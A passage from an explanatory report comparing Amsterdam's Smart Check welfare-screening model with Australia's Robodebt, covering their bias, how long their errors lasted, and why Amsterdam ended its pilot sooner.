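| Incorruptibility | Two officials misled people who were checking the scheme | Several inputs came from official records, which are harder to fake |
| Predictability | The same result every time, but contrary to the Act | Results in the pilot differed from those in the tests |

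Smart Check came much closer than Robodebt to meeting the requirements, but its flags were still biased. The clearest difference between the two systems is how long their errors lasted. Amsterdam ended Smart Check within months of the first flags that could affect anyone, after about 1,600 applications. Robodebt ran for more than four years and produced false debts for over 400,000 people.

The requirements don't explain all of this difference. Amsterdam was running a small trial, soon after a national scandal had shown what could go wrong, whereas the Australian government was counting on the money from Robodebt. Two cases are also too few to show how much each requirement contributed. Amsterdam's interpretable model probably wasn't decisive, since Robodebt's formula was even easier to follow, and nobody found the reversed bias by reading Smart Check's curves. It seems to have mattered more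 that the city had decided in advance what would count as failure, collected the results, and had someone in charge who was willing to act on them.

Openness also didn't keep the public record accurate. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do. Amsterdam has returned to screening by caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.
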